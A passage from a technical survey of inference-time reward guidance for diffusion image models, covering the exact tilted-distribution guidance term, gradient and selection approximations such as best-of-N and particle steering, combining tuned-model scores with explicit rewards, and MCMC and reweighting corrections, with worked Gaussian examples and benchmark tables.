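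A separate reward model is also easier to audit. Before any generator uses it, testers can compare its scores with people's judgments of the same images, which may show that it scores poorly. They can also log its score for every image the system delivers. A preference-tuned model's implicit reward for a finished image is much harder to compute. Some rewards also exist only as separate programs. Uehara and colleagues note that in molecular design, much of the useful feedback comes from physics simulations that can't be differentiated.

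In the experiments below, an explicit reward acts alone, without the score difference of a tuned model.

### The exact guidance term

The target is the reference distribution tilted by the reward,

$$p^{*}(x_0 \mid c) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)\, \exp\!\left( \lambda\, r(c,x_0) \right),$$

which is also the optimum of a tuning run with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. A sampler needs the score of this distribution at every noise level. Adding noise to it gives

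$$p^{*}_t(x_t \mid c) \;\propto\; \int p(x_t \mid x_0)\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)\, e^{\lambda r(c,x_0)}\, dx_0 .$$

By Bayes' rule, $p(x_t \mid x_0)\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)$ equals $p_{\mathrm{ref},t}(x_t \mid c)\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0 \mid x_t, c)$. The first of these factors doesn't depend on $x_0$ and comes out of the integral. What remains inside is an average over the images that the reference model might still produce from $x_t$:

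$$p^{*}_t(x_t \mid c) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref},t}(x_t \mid c)\, h_t(x_t), \qquad h_t(x_t) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[ e^{\lambda r(c,x_0)} \mid x_t \right].$$

The gradient of the logarithm is the reference score plus the exact guidance term, $\nabla \log h_t(x_t)$. Probabilists call $h_t$ Doob's h-function. Its logarithm is the soft value function from earlier, divided by $\beta$.

Tweedie's formula gives a second way to write the same term. Applying it to both the tilted and the reference distribution and subtracting leaves

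$$\nabla \log h_t(x_t) = \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2} \left( \hat{x}_0^{*}(x_t) - \hat{x}_0(x_t) \right),$$

where $\hat{x}_0$ is the ordinary clean estimate and $\hat{x}_0^{*}$ averages the same possible endings after weighting each by $e^{\lambda r}$. The exact term therefore points from the average ending towards the average good ending. This form contains no derivative of the reward, so it also works for rewards that have none.

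### The reward gradient at the clean estimate

Neither form is computable, because both average over every possible ending. The most common shortcut makes two simplifications. One replaces the logarithm of an average exponential with a plain average:

$$\log \mathbb{E}\!\left[ e^{\lambda r(c,x_0)} \mid x_t \right] \approx \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[ r(c,x_0) \mid x_t \right].$$

The largest omitted term is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2$ times the variance of the reward over the possible endings, so the approximation is worst when $\lambda$ is large and much is still undecided. The other simplification moves the average inside the reward, replacing $\mathbb{E}[r(c,x_0) \mid x_t]$ with $r(c, \hat{x}_0(x_t))$. That would be exact for a linear reward. For a neural network scoring a blur, it can be far off. Together they give the familiar guidance rule:

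$$s = s_{\mathrm{ref}} + \lambda\, \nabla_{x_t}\, r\!\left( c, \hat{x}_0(x_t) \right).$$

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, measured the gap between the approximate and true values of $\log h_t$ and found that it grows with $\lambda$. They also tested Universal Guidance, a well-known version of the rule, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward as the guiding reward. The method over-optimised the reward, raising ImageReward from about zero to 0.33 while HPS, another preference scorer, fell from 0.263 to 0.236 and the GenEval score fell from 0.426 to 0.355.

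The rule is also slow and uses a lot of memory. The clean estimate depends on the generator's output, so each step has to send a gradient back through the reward model, the image decoder and the whole generator. In the same test, the time to make four images rose from 7 to 58 seconds, and memory use from 8.9 to 28.2 gigabytes. *RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) shortens the backward pass by stopping it at one late attention block. It perturbs that block's attention in the direction that lowers the reward, then extrapolates away from the resulting prediction. On two FLUX.2 models, this took 30 to 65 per cent less time than the competing gradient and search methods and reached a higher score on the reward model used for guidance. It still works by raising the reward of the clean estimate, so it doesn't by itself address over-optimisation.

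### Best-of-N and particle steering

Selection does not use gradients. In best-of-N, the reference model generates $N$ finished images for a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the image with the highest score. The reward can be any program that outputs a number, and the operator needs no access to the generator's internals. However, each returned image requires $N$ full generations. In Kim and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the selected image's average ImageReward was 0.74 with 4 images, 1.13 with 16 and 1.35 with 64.

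Best-of-N can make a category of image at most $N$ times as common as it is under the reference model. The selected image can belong to the category only if at least one of the $N$ draws does, and the probability of that is at most $N$ times the probability for a single draw. This limits drift from the reference, keeping the KL divergence below $\log N$. The same limit makes best-of-N inefficient when good images are rare. If 1 image in 100 is good, 64 draws contain a good one only 47 per cent of the time.

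Particle steering applies selection during sampling:

1. Start $K$ samples, called particles, from different noise and denoise them in parallel with the reference model.
2. At chosen noise levels, compute each particle's clean estimate and score it.
3. Give each particle the weight $\exp(\lambda \times \text{change in score since the last check})$.
4. Draw $K$ particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. High scorers get copied and low scorers tend to disappear.
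5. Continue denoising with fresh noise, so that copies drift apart. At the end, use the finished images' actual rewards for the last weighting.

Basing each weight on the change in score keeps the sampler from counting the same reward twice, so the weights over a whole trajectory multiply to $\exp(\lambda r(c,x_0))$, the factor in the target. Early scores come from blurry images and can be inaccurate, which wastes particles, but the particles still approach the tilted distribution as $K$ grows.

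The waste is severe with few particles. Suppose four particles score 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 at the first check, and $\lambda = 2$. Their weights are 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 54.6, so resampling gives the best one an average of 83 per cent of the places, or 3.3 of 4. Kim and colleagues found that the final images were nearly identical with four particles. When they kept the best final particle, steering scored 0.69 with 4 particles, compared with 0.74 for best-of-N. Steering scored higher with 8 particles, at 1.02 compared with 0.95, and reached 1.44 with 64.

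Steering $K$ particles takes $K$ generator runs plus $K$ reward calls at each check, with no backward pass. Wang and colleagues attribute the main inefficiency to the proposals, because the reference model moves the particles and the reward is applied only afterwards, when most of them may already be in poor regions. The ideal correction would tilt each denoising step by $h_t$, giving all particles equal weights. They train an approximation to $h_t$ in cautious steps, which gives up some of the convenience of steering without training. A preference-tuned model could also make the proposals.

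### Are we really tilting?

Gradient methods move samples to places the reference model might rarely reach, and it isn't clear that they move them by the right amount. In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi (June 2026) study the case where the sampler draws $k$ possible endings from the current state and replaces the expectation in $h_t$ with an average over them. They call this the plug-in estimate. Each ending takes extra computation, so $k$ is usually small.

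At $k = 1$ the estimate contains the logarithm of a single exponential, and the two cancel. For a smooth reward, the average of the remaining term is $\lambda \nabla \mathbb{E}[r \mid x_t]$, the result of the first simplification above. Because every step uses fresh draws, the random errors average out as the steps become finer, but the bias remains.

The simplest example has a single number in place of an image. Let the reference distribution be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the reward be $-(x-2)^2$, which peaks at 2. Given a noisy state, the possible endings are normal with mean $\hat{x}_0$ and some variance $s_t^2$. The average in $h_t$ then has a closed form, and the exact guidance is

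$$\nabla \log h_t(x_t) = \frac{\lambda}{1 + 2\lambda s_t^2}\, \nabla_{x_t}\, r(\hat{x}_0(x_t)) .$$

The one-draw estimate and the reward gradient at the clean estimate coincide here because $s_t^2$ doesn't depend on $x_t$, and both lack the denominator. The denominator matters most early in sampling, when $s_t^2$ is large. Many endings are still possible then, and the ones near 2 dominate the exponential average, so moving the state changes that average less than it changes the reward of the average ending.

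The closed-form results for the finished samples are:

| $\lambda$ | Exact mean | Exact variance | One-draw mean | One-draw variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.15 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 1.71 | 0.14 | 2.52 | 0.002 |

At a low weight the two nearly agree. At $\lambda = 1$ the one-draw samples cluster beyond the point of highest reward. They overshoot because the clean estimate is an average, which the reference distribution pulls towards 0. To raise that average to 2, the sampler has to push the state so far that the final sample lands past 2.

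In this example, the sampling approximation causes over-optimisation even though the reward is perfect. Flaws in neural reward models, which researchers often blame for over-optimisation, are real but play no part here. Drawing more endings helps slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the distance between the $k$-draw and one-draw results grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log k}$, so going from 8 draws to 64 raises this upper bound by only about 40 per cent.

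Their remedy is to put the missing denominator back. For a Gaussian with variance $V$ and the mixture $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, the damped schedule is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda}{1 + 2\lambda s_t^2}, \qquad s_t^2 = \frac{V t^2}{t^2 + (1-t)^2 V} .$$

With $\lambda = V = 1$, the weight starts at 0.33 in pure noise, reaches 0.5 halfway and approaches 1 at the end. This recovers the exact result in the example and adds no computation. A lower constant weight can't do the same, since $\lambda = 0.44$ gives the right mean but a variance of 0.41 instead of 0.33. For images, $V$ is unknown, so the engineer tunes it by hand.

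The analysis assumes a noise schedule that makes the finished sample independent of the starting noise. Schedules used in practice don't fully achieve this independence. This causes the opposite error, with too little movement and too much spread, which partly hides the overshoot.

Dandapanthula and Boffi then guided FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter image model. With blueness as the reward, constant-weight guidance made the image so blue that it lost the artist and candles described in the prompt. With brightness in one corner as the reward, it removed a welder from the scene. With ImageReward, it failed to produce the requested split view of a miner above and below ground. Damped guidance kept the artist, the welder and the split, and matched or beat eight draws per step with an eighth of the computation. The evidence is mostly side-by-side images for single prompts, so it shows that the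 failure happens but doesn't establish how often it happens.

Damping doesn't help a sampler that is heading for the wrong kind of image. Image distributions contain many clusters, or modes. For one prompt, some images may have a readable neon sign and others a garbled one. Exact guidance pulls the sampler toward each mode with a strength that grows with the mode's exponentiated reward, even when the mode is far from the current state. But when guidance is estimated from a few final images sampled from the current state, nearly all of them fall in the nearest mode, so a better mode elsewhere hardly affects the estimate.

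In an extreme example, there are two equally common clusters, one on each side of zero, and the reward subtracts $R$ on the left. The correct tilt puts a share $1/(1+e^{-\lambda R})$ on the right, which is about 95 per cent when $\lambda R = 3$. The plug-in sampler leaves that share at 50 per cent for any finite $k$, because the reward is flat within each cluster and so has no gradient there. Running the sampler $n$ times and keeping the result with the highest reward gives a share of $1 - 2^{-n}$, which is 94 per cent for $n = 4$.

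Best-of-N can thus choose between modes, which the gradient can't. However, it doesn't weight the modes in proportion to their rewards. Ten runs yield the higher-reward mode 99.9 per cent of the time, whether $R$ is large or small. On FLUX, with a vision-language model judging whether a sign clearly read "ECLIPSE", damping improved the reward slightly and best-of-N improved it substantially. Dandapanthula and Boffi recommend damping within a mode and best-of-N for choosing between modes.

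### The missing anchor

These results also show that the exact tilt has the same KL anchor as an ideal tuning run with $\beta = 1/\lambda$, contrary to the claim by Xie and colleagues that reward steering has none. The approximations weaken this anchor.

In the Gaussian example with $\lambda = 1$, the exact tilt has an average reward of −0.78 and a KL divergence of 1.10, so its KL-regularised objective is −1.88. The one-draw sampler's reward is 0.62 higher, at −0.16, but its divergence is 1.78 higher, at 2.88, which lowers the objective to −3.04. This is still better than unguided sampling, which has an objective of −5.

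The criticism is therefore wrong about the target but largely right about common practice. For images, the damage is also hard to measure directly, because the divergence of the finished images from the reference is hard to compute. Researchers have to infer it using reward models that were not used for guidance.

### Remedies that need only reward values

The plug-in estimate is biased because it takes the logarithm of a small average. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Steepest Guidance*, remove the logarithm by changing the goal. At each step they choose the push that adds the most expected final reward for its KL cost, which works out as $\lambda \nabla \mathbb{E}[r \mid x_t]$. They estimate it from $k$ sampled endings as

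$$\frac{\lambda}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} r(c, x_0^{i})\, \nabla_{x_t} \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0^{i} \mid x_t, c) .$$

For each ending, the estimate includes the direction that makes that ending more probable, multiplied by the ending's reward. The estimate is unbiased if the endings are exact draws, and computing it doesn't require differentiating the reward.

A method can be unbiased for this goal without sampling from the tilt. For a smooth reward, the direction is again the average one-draw direction. In the Gaussian example at $\lambda = 1$, the method's noisy sampler would give a mean of 1.73 and a variance of 0.25. These are closer to the exact values of 1.33 and 0.33, but the guidance is still too strong. Takakura and colleagues therefore add a regularised version, which pulls samples back towards regions that are common under the reference and injects extra noise. Together, these two changes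 have the effect of a KL penalty.

One comparison of the versions used two clusters, at −3 and 3, with a reward of 10 for positive values. Guidance that estimated the exact term from a few endings sometimes missed the right cluster. Steepest guidance reached it but distorted its shape, and the regularised version came close to the correct distribution.

On images, the unregularised method raised FLUX's ImageReward from 0.05 to 1.66, against 0.92 for a method that selects among candidate next states. It also improved compressibility, which has no gradient, from −14.35 to −5.25 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the selection method reached only −13.54. These figures come from 32 images of a lion generated from a single prompt, and each measures the reward that the method was maximising, so they are evidence that it optimises strongly but not that it avoids over-optimising. There is better evidence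 that the regularised version avoids this, since it kept ImageReward higher at a given level of blueness.

Kim and colleagues' method, LiDAR, starts from the difference between the two clean estimates. Before sampling, it generates perhaps 50 rough images for the prompt, in about five steps each, and scores them. At a noisy state $x_t$, it then computes two weighted averages of these images. The first weights each image only by how likely it is to turn into $x_t$ when noised, and the second also multiplies that weight by $e^{\lambda r}$. The guidance is the difference between the two averages, scaled by the noise level. The reward model scores only completed images, each once, and no gradient passes through any network. LiDAR resembles AlignGraft but uses a weak sampler's reweighted output in place of a small tuned model.

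Kim and colleagues fix $\lambda$ at 5,000, so a 0.01 increase in ImageReward multiplies an image's weight by $e^{50}$. Unless distance outweighs the reward, the sampler moves toward the rough image with the highest reward. The KL penalty in the formula has almost no effect at this setting, but the guidance still limits the samples, because it can only steer them toward combinations of images that the reference model produced.

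*Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, drops the lookahead images. The method, BoNG, runs several particles, scores their clean estimates at chosen steps, and picks the best particle. It then pushes the others so that their clean estimates move towards that particle's. This is the limit of infinite $\lambda$, with the current particles as the only candidates. Unlike particle steering, BoNG doesn't copy particles, so they stay distinct. The generator has already computed the clean estimates, so the main extra computation is the reward calls.

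The averages below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 guided by ImageReward, with four images per prompt. CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, and DATE is a gradient method that adjusts the prompt's internal representation.

| Method | ImageReward | CLIP score | GenEval | Seconds for four images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.00 | 0.271 | 0.426 | 7.1 |
| Universal Guidance | 0.33 | 0.262 | 0.355 | 58.4 |
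| DATE | 0.36 | 0.274 | 0.438 | 32.9 |
| LiDAR | 0.38 | 0.278 | 0.478 | 13.4 |
| BoNG | 0.51 | 0.280 | 0.511 | 8.1 |

LiDAR and BoNG raised all three scores, including the two that did not guide sampling, while Universal Guidance raised only the one that guided it. On the larger SDXL, LiDAR raised GenEval from 0.545 to 0.585 in 98 seconds, while DATE took 272 seconds to reach 0.570. With a one-step distilled model for the lookahead images, LiDAR reached 0.598 in 79 seconds.

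The advantage over plain selection is less certain. Kim and colleagues compared the best image from BoNG with the best from best-of-N and particle steering, and BoNG came first or tied in 29 of 36 comparisons. Twelve of those comparisons used ImageReward, the reward model that guided the sampling, and BoNG led in 11 of them. On GenEval it led in 6 of 12, including one of the six on SDXL. The engineer also has to find which part of the sampling process to guide for each new model. If guidance starts too early, the estimates of the clean image are too blurry to rank reliably, and if it starts too late, the image's layout is already fixed.

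## Adding the two guidance directions at each step

At every noisy state, the score difference and the reward gradient are both vectors with one entry per image coordinate. An engineer with a tuned model and a separate reward model can therefore weight each vector separately, add them, and use the sum to guide an ordinary sampler.

### The joint target

The distribution behind this idea combines the two tilts that earlier sections applied separately:

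$$p_{\mathrm{joint}}(x \mid c) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c) \left( \frac{p_{\mathrm{tuned}}(x \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)} \right)^{w} \exp\!\left( \lambda\, r(c,x) \right).$$

Lu and colleagues write the implicit reward of a pair of models as a difference between two KL divergences. Adding $\lambda r$ to their objective and collecting terms shows what the joint target maximises:

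$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{p}[r] \;-\; (1-w)\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;-\; w\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{tuned}}).$$

When $w$ is between 0 and 1, the objective penalizes distance from both the reference and the tuned model. At $w = 1$ the reference drops out, and the target is the tuned model tilted by the explicit reward. Above 1 the coefficient on the reference is negative, so the objective favors distance from the reference, and only the tuned model and the reward can constrain the distribution.

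Taking the gradient of the logarithm turns the product into a sum. On clean images the result is exact. For noisy states, the sampler substitutes the models' noisy scores and the reward gradient at the clean estimate:

$$s_{\mathrm{joint}} = s_{\mathrm{ref}} + w \left( s_{\mathrm{tuned}} - s_{\mathrm{ref}} \right) + \lambda\, \nabla_{x_t}\, r\!\left( c, \hat{x}_0(x_t) \right).$$

No published system appears to use exactly this rule, which is best treated as a combination of known parts. Lu and colleagues come closest, but they use PickScore through particle steering, and their only guidance gradient comes from pairs of models. TailorPO-G, a training method from *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025), also combines preference optimisation with a reward gradient, but it uses the gradient during tuning, to push the preferred noisy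 sample further ahead of the rejected one. The case $w = 1$ requires nothing new, since it is an ordinary reward-gradient method run on a tuned checkpoint, and Uehara and colleagues recommend, in general terms, steering tuned models.

### One step of the sampler

Starting from pure noise, the sampler repeats the following at each noise level:

1. Run the reference and tuned models on $x_t$ and convert their outputs to scores. This takes two forward passes, or four with classifier-free guidance.
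2. Combine them into $s_w = s_{\mathrm{ref}} + w(s_{\mathrm{tuned}} - s_{\mathrm{ref}})$.
3. Compute the clean estimate from $s_w$ with Tweedie's formula, decode it into pixels if the models work in a latent space, and run the reward model on it.
4. Send the gradient of the reward back through the reward model, the decoder and both generators to $x_t$.
5. Add $\lambda$ times that gradient to $s_w$ and take the sampler's usual step.

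With 50 steps and classifier-free guidance, the two generators make 200 forward passes, twice as many as a single model. At each step, the reward term adds a forward pass through the decoder and reward model, and a backward pass through both of these and the generators. Memory must therefore hold both generators and their intermediate values. At $w = 1$, the engineer can drop the reference model, which halves the generator computation.

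The backward pass takes much less compute if the engineer treats the predicted noise as a constant. Backpropagation then no longer goes through the generators, and the gradient becomes the reward's gradient at the clean estimate, divided by $\alpha_t$. However, this ignores how the predicted noise changes with $x_t$, and the resulting vector is generally no longer the gradient of any function.

As in AlignGraft, the models must be compatible. Lu and colleagues also require a shared convention for classifier-free guidance, because the convention affects the meaning of $w$. If the sampler applies a guidance scale of 7.5 to each model before subtracting, the difference is 7.5 times the change that tuning made to the prompted score, minus 6.5 times the change it made to the unprompted score. This difference is about as large as the change to either score only if tuning changed both in much the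 same way. Classifier-free guidance doesn't rescale the reward gradient, so changing the guidance scale can alter the balance between the two signals even with $w$ and $\lambda$ fixed.

### Counting the same reward twice

Suppose the developers tuned the model on the same reward $r$ that the engineer now adds explicitly. For an ideal tuned model, the density ratio is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, and the joint target becomes

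$$p_{\mathrm{joint}}(x \mid c) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\, \exp\!\left[ \left( \frac{w}{\beta} + \lambda \right) r(c,x) \right].$$

If $\beta = 0.5$, $w = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, the total tilt is $2 + 2 = 4$, the same as tuning with a KL coefficient of 0.25. An engineer who sets $\lambda = 2$ expecting an overall KL coefficient of 0.5 gets twice the intended tilt. Setting $w = 2$ without the reward model would give the same target.

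In practice, the two rewards are more likely to overlap than to be identical. If each is the sum of true quality, an error shared by both, and an error of its own, then with $w/\beta = \lambda = 2$ the joint target multiplies quality and the shared error by 4, and each separate error by 2. The second signal therefore reduces the separate errors relative to quality, but not the shared error. A model tuned on Pick-a-Pic and steered by PickScore probably has many shared errors.

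### Why the summed scores miss the target

Like classifier-free guidance, the sum $s_w$ only approximates its target, even with perfect networks. Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, explain the problem for a product of two densities $q_1$ and $q_2$. Reverse diffusion needs the score of the noised product,

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log \int q_1(x_0)\, q_2(x_0)\, p(x_t \mid x_0)\, dx_0 ,$$

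but adding the models' scores gives

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log \int q_1(x_0)\, p(x_t \mid x_0)\, dx_0 \;+\; \nabla_{x_t} \log \int q_2(x_0)\, p(x_t \mid x_0)\, dx_0 .$$

The first expression multiplies the densities and then blurs the product, while the second blurs each density before multiplying. Lu and colleagues describe the same mismatch for ratios of densities. *Diffusion Generative Modelling for Divide-and-Conquer MCMC* (2024) points out that summing the scores fails even for Gaussians, because it gives the score of a Gaussian with the wrong mean and variance.

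A small example shows the size of the error. Let the reference be $N(0,1)$ and the tuned model $N(0,0.5)$, with $w = 2$ and no explicit reward. For Gaussians with the same mean, the inverse variances add with the same weights as the scores, so the target's inverse variance is $-1 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 = 3$ and its variance is 1/3. Adding noise of variance 1 should raise this to 1.33. But at that noise level the two models have variances of 2 and 1.5, and their weighted inverse variances sum to $-0.5 + 1.33 = 0.83$. This gives a variance of 1.20 instead of 1.33, so the summed scores pull too hard towards the centre.

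An explicit reward can define the same target. In this example the log-ratio of the two models is $-x^2/2$ plus a constant, so using the tuned model at $w = 1$ and adding $r = -x^2/2$ with $\lambda = 1$ also gives a target with variance 1/3. The table compares the options, and its last column gives the variance of finished samples from the standard noisy sampler with very fine steps.

| Method | Variance implied at noise variance 1 | Variance of finished samples |
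|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| $w = 2$, no explicit reward | 1.20 | 0.29 |
| $w = 1$, $\lambda = 1$, clean estimate from the tuned model | 1.29 | 0.32 |
| $w = 1$, $\lambda = 1$, clean estimate from the reference | 1.09 | 0.27 |

All three approximations make the samples too alike, and the choice of clean estimate matters more than the choice between implicit and explicit reward. The reason becomes clear from the general formula. Write $R$ for the ratio $p_{\mathrm{tuned}}/p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ on clean images. Averaging $R$ over the endings that the reference might still produce from $x_t$ gives the ratio of the two noisy densities. The exact guidance, beyond the reference score, is the gradient of

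$$\log \mathbb{E}\!\left[ R^{w} e^{\lambda r} \mid x_t \right],$$

whereas the additive rule, with the reference's clean estimate and a roughly linear reward, follows the gradient of

$$w \log \mathbb{E}[R \mid x_t] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[r \mid x_t].$$

Expanding both for small rewards, the largest terms that the additive rule leaves out are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w(w-1)\, \mathrm{Var}(\log R) \;+\; w\lambda\, \mathrm{Cov}(\log R, r) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \lambda^2\, \mathrm{Var}(r),$$

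with the variances and the covariance taken over the possible endings. The term in $\mathrm{Var}(\log R)$ is the score-summing error, which vanishes at $w = 0$ and $w = 1$. The term in $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is the reward gradient's own error, familiar from guidance by the reward alone. The covariance arises only when a sampler uses both signals, and it is large when the two rewards rank the possible endings alike.

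Computing the clean estimate from $s_w$ supplies the missing covariance, to this order of approximation. The combined estimate is already shifted towards the final images that the tuned model favours, so the reward model scores something closer to the image that the sampler will produce. This is why the algorithm includes step 3. With a neural reward model and a blurry estimate, the linear approximation can fail badly, and the ranking in the table may not hold.

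### Targets that do not exist

Above $w = 1$, the joint target may be impossible to normalise, as with the tuned model alone. In the earlier example, with a reference of $N(0,1)$ and a tuned variance of 2, the product was already flat at $w = 2$. At $w = 3$ the inverse variance is

$$-2 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.5 = -0.5 ,$$

so the "density" grows without limit away from the centre and no such distribution exists. Adding the explicit reward $-x^2/2$ with $\lambda = 1$ raises the inverse variance to 0.5, which restores a proper target with variance 2.

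In this example, an engineer would see strange outputs but no numerical error. The summed scores point towards the centre while the noise variance is above 1. They reverse only near the end, when too little sampling time remains for the samples to diverge. The standard noisy sampler finishes with a variance of 12.4, more than six times that of either model.

For an image model, this happens even if the tuned model is wider than the reference in only one direction, though the threshold for $w$ depends on how much wider it is. If tuning raises the variance by 10 per cent in some direction, a Gaussian target exists for any $w$ below 11.

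The penalty $-x^2/2$ makes the integral finite because it falls without limit far from the centre. A bounded reward can't do this, because it only multiplies the density by a factor between two fixed positive values, which leaves the integral infinite. PickScore is bounded because it is a scaled similarity between image and prompt, so it can't make an improper target proper, although it can lower the share of bad images within a proper one.

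### Corrections by repeated moves

Du and colleagues correct the composition error without computing the score of the noised product. Their sampler pauses at each noise level and makes several small random moves there:

$$x \;\leftarrow\; x + \frac{\delta^2}{2}\, s_{\mathrm{sum}}(x) + \delta z , \qquad z \sim N(0, I).$$

These are Langevin moves, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). With enough small steps, the samples converge to the distribution whose score is $s_{\mathrm{sum}}$. This distribution differs from the noised target, which is acceptable because the sequence of such distributions starts from simple noise and ends at the clean target, so the sampler can follow it from one noise level to the next.

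The same argument applies to the joint rule if the backward pass is complete. At zero noise the clean estimate equals the sample, so the approximation in the reward term also disappears. However, the moves are local and are unlikely to take a sample from one cluster of images to another.

In Du and colleagues' two-dimensional test, samples drawn from a product of distributions by ordinary reverse diffusion had an average log-likelihood of −6.47, and adding Langevin moves raised it to 1.79. A model with more reverse steps and the same amount of computation reached only −2.92, which suggests that the extra computation wasn't the main reason for the gain. To generate scenes with five cubes, they then composed a one-cube model with itself. The share of images with every cube in the right position rose from 57.4 to 60.2 per cent with Langevin moves, and to 62.3 per cent with Hamiltonian moves,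 which give each sample momentum.

An ImageNet experiment looks closer to using an explicit reward, because a separate classifier supplied the guidance gradient. Accuracy rose from 18.6 per cent with reverse diffusion to 65.8 with Langevin moves and 89.9 with Hamiltonian ones. Du and colleagues trained the classifier on noisy images and gave it a weight of 1. By Bayes' rule, adding its gradient to the diffusion model's score is then exact if both networks are perfect. The moves must therefore have corrected some error other than the composition, such as inaccurate networks or coarse steps.

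A Metropolis test can make the moves more accurate by rejecting some of them, but it compares densities, which an ordinary diffusion model doesn't output. Du and colleagues therefore trained models that output an unnormalised log-density and differentiated it to get the score. This raised the five-cube figure to 72.7 per cent but doubled memory use and computation. *MCMC-Correction of Score-Based Diffusion Models for Model Composition* (2023) derives a similar test from ordinary pretrained models without further training, and reports gains close to those of the density-based models.

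The repeated moves alone can make sampling five times slower. In the joint rule, each move would also need a new reward gradient. Kim and colleagues timed Universal Guidance, a reward-gradient sampler, at 58 seconds for four small images. A fivefold increase would bring that to nearly five minutes.

### Corrections by reweighting

Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, leave the summed scores alone and correct the samples by weighting them. They run many particles with the ordinary additive rule and derive how each particle's weight $W$ must change for the weighted collection to follow the right distributions. For the implicit part of the joint target, the formula is

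$$d \log W = \tfrac{1}{2}\, g_t^2\, w(w-1)\, \left\| s_{\mathrm{tuned}} - s_{\mathrm{ref}} \right\|^2 dt ,$$

where $g_t$ sets how much fresh noise the sampler adds and time runs towards the clean image. The factor $w(w-1)$ is the same one that appeared in the expansion, so the weights stay constant at $w = 0$ and $w = 1$. Above 1, a particle gains weight where the two models' scores differ most. In the Gaussian example that happens far from the centre, so reweighting favours outlying particles and widens the collection from a variance of 0.29 towards 0.33.

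The sampler has already computed both scores, so calculating the weight requires no extra network pass. The extra compute comes from running multiple particles. Skreta and colleagues tested the corrector on SDXL with classifier-free guidance, which combines scores in the same way. They used eight prompts, each describing two objects in two colours.

| Sampler | Guidance scale | CLIP score | ImageReward | GenEval |
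|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 7.5 | 36.71 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Corrector, full weights | 5.5 | 36.72 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Corrector, reduced weights | 5.5 | 37.85 | 1.13 | 0.28 |

With full weights, a few particles dominated and the batch became nearly identical, so Skreta and colleagues ran 64 particles for each image they kept. The second version divides the weights by a constant and resamples only during part of the process. A batch of 1,024 particles then yielded about 16 distinct images. Reducing the weights makes the correction inexact, but it produced the best scores. The result is encouraging for prompts of this kind, but the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of correcting the composition, because the guidance scale also differed and the baseline had no selection among 64 candidates.

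A test on molecules better matches the case of two separate goals. Skreta and colleagues multiplied two distributions, each conditioned on a different protein, to find molecules that bind to both. With both densities squared, the corrector raised the average product of the two predicted binding scores from 68.1 to 75.5, although results varied widely between protein pairs. Diversity fell from 0.88 to 0.81, and the share of molecules that passed a combined quality test fell from 27 to 23 per cent.

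The corrector extends to the joint rule. In small steps, the change in log-weight gains two terms:

$$\lambda \left[ r(c, \hat{x}_0(x_{t-1})) - r(c, \hat{x}_0(x_t)) \right] + \log \frac{M_w(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)}{M_{\mathrm{joint}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)} .$$

Here $M_w$ is the step distribution without the reward gradient, and $M_{\mathrm{joint}}$ includes it. The difference in rewards applies the explicit tilt, and the ratio removes the part that the gradient has already applied. Both step distributions are Gaussian, so the ratio takes little compute to evaluate. This version is also a construction, and its weights would vary more than those for the implicit part alone, which makes the loss of diversity on SDXL a serious concern. *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) instead computes particle weights for products using energy functions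 that approximate each model's log-density.

### Does guidance keep samples near the data?

A sampler can miss the target distribution by generating plausible images in the wrong proportions. In *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance*, Cao, Wu and Chandramoorthy (2026) study whether guided samples stay near the support, which is the set of samples that the data distribution can produce.

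They consider data made of several categories, each filling its own closed, bounded and convex region, and these regions do not overlap. Guidance pushes the sample towards one category. They prove that, given exact scores and sufficiently fine steps, the sample converges to the chosen category's region from any starting point and for any guidance scale $\gamma \ge 1$. The result holds whether or not the sampler adds fresh noise.

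The proof treats guidance as a balance of forces. Let $z$ be the noisy state divided by $\alpha_t$, $m_{\mathrm{cat}}$ the average possible ending within the chosen category, and $m_{\mathrm{all}}$ the average over all categories. For the sampler without fresh noise, the movement of $z$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2} \left[ \left( m_{\mathrm{cat}} - z \right) + (\gamma - 1) \left( m_{\mathrm{cat}} - m_{\mathrm{all}} \right) \right].$$

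Because the region is convex, $m_{\mathrm{cat}}$ lies inside it and the first difference always pulls the sample inwards. The second difference is the extra push from strong guidance. As the sample's category becomes settled, the two averages converge and this push weakens, while the division by $\sigma_t^2$ makes the inward pull very strong.

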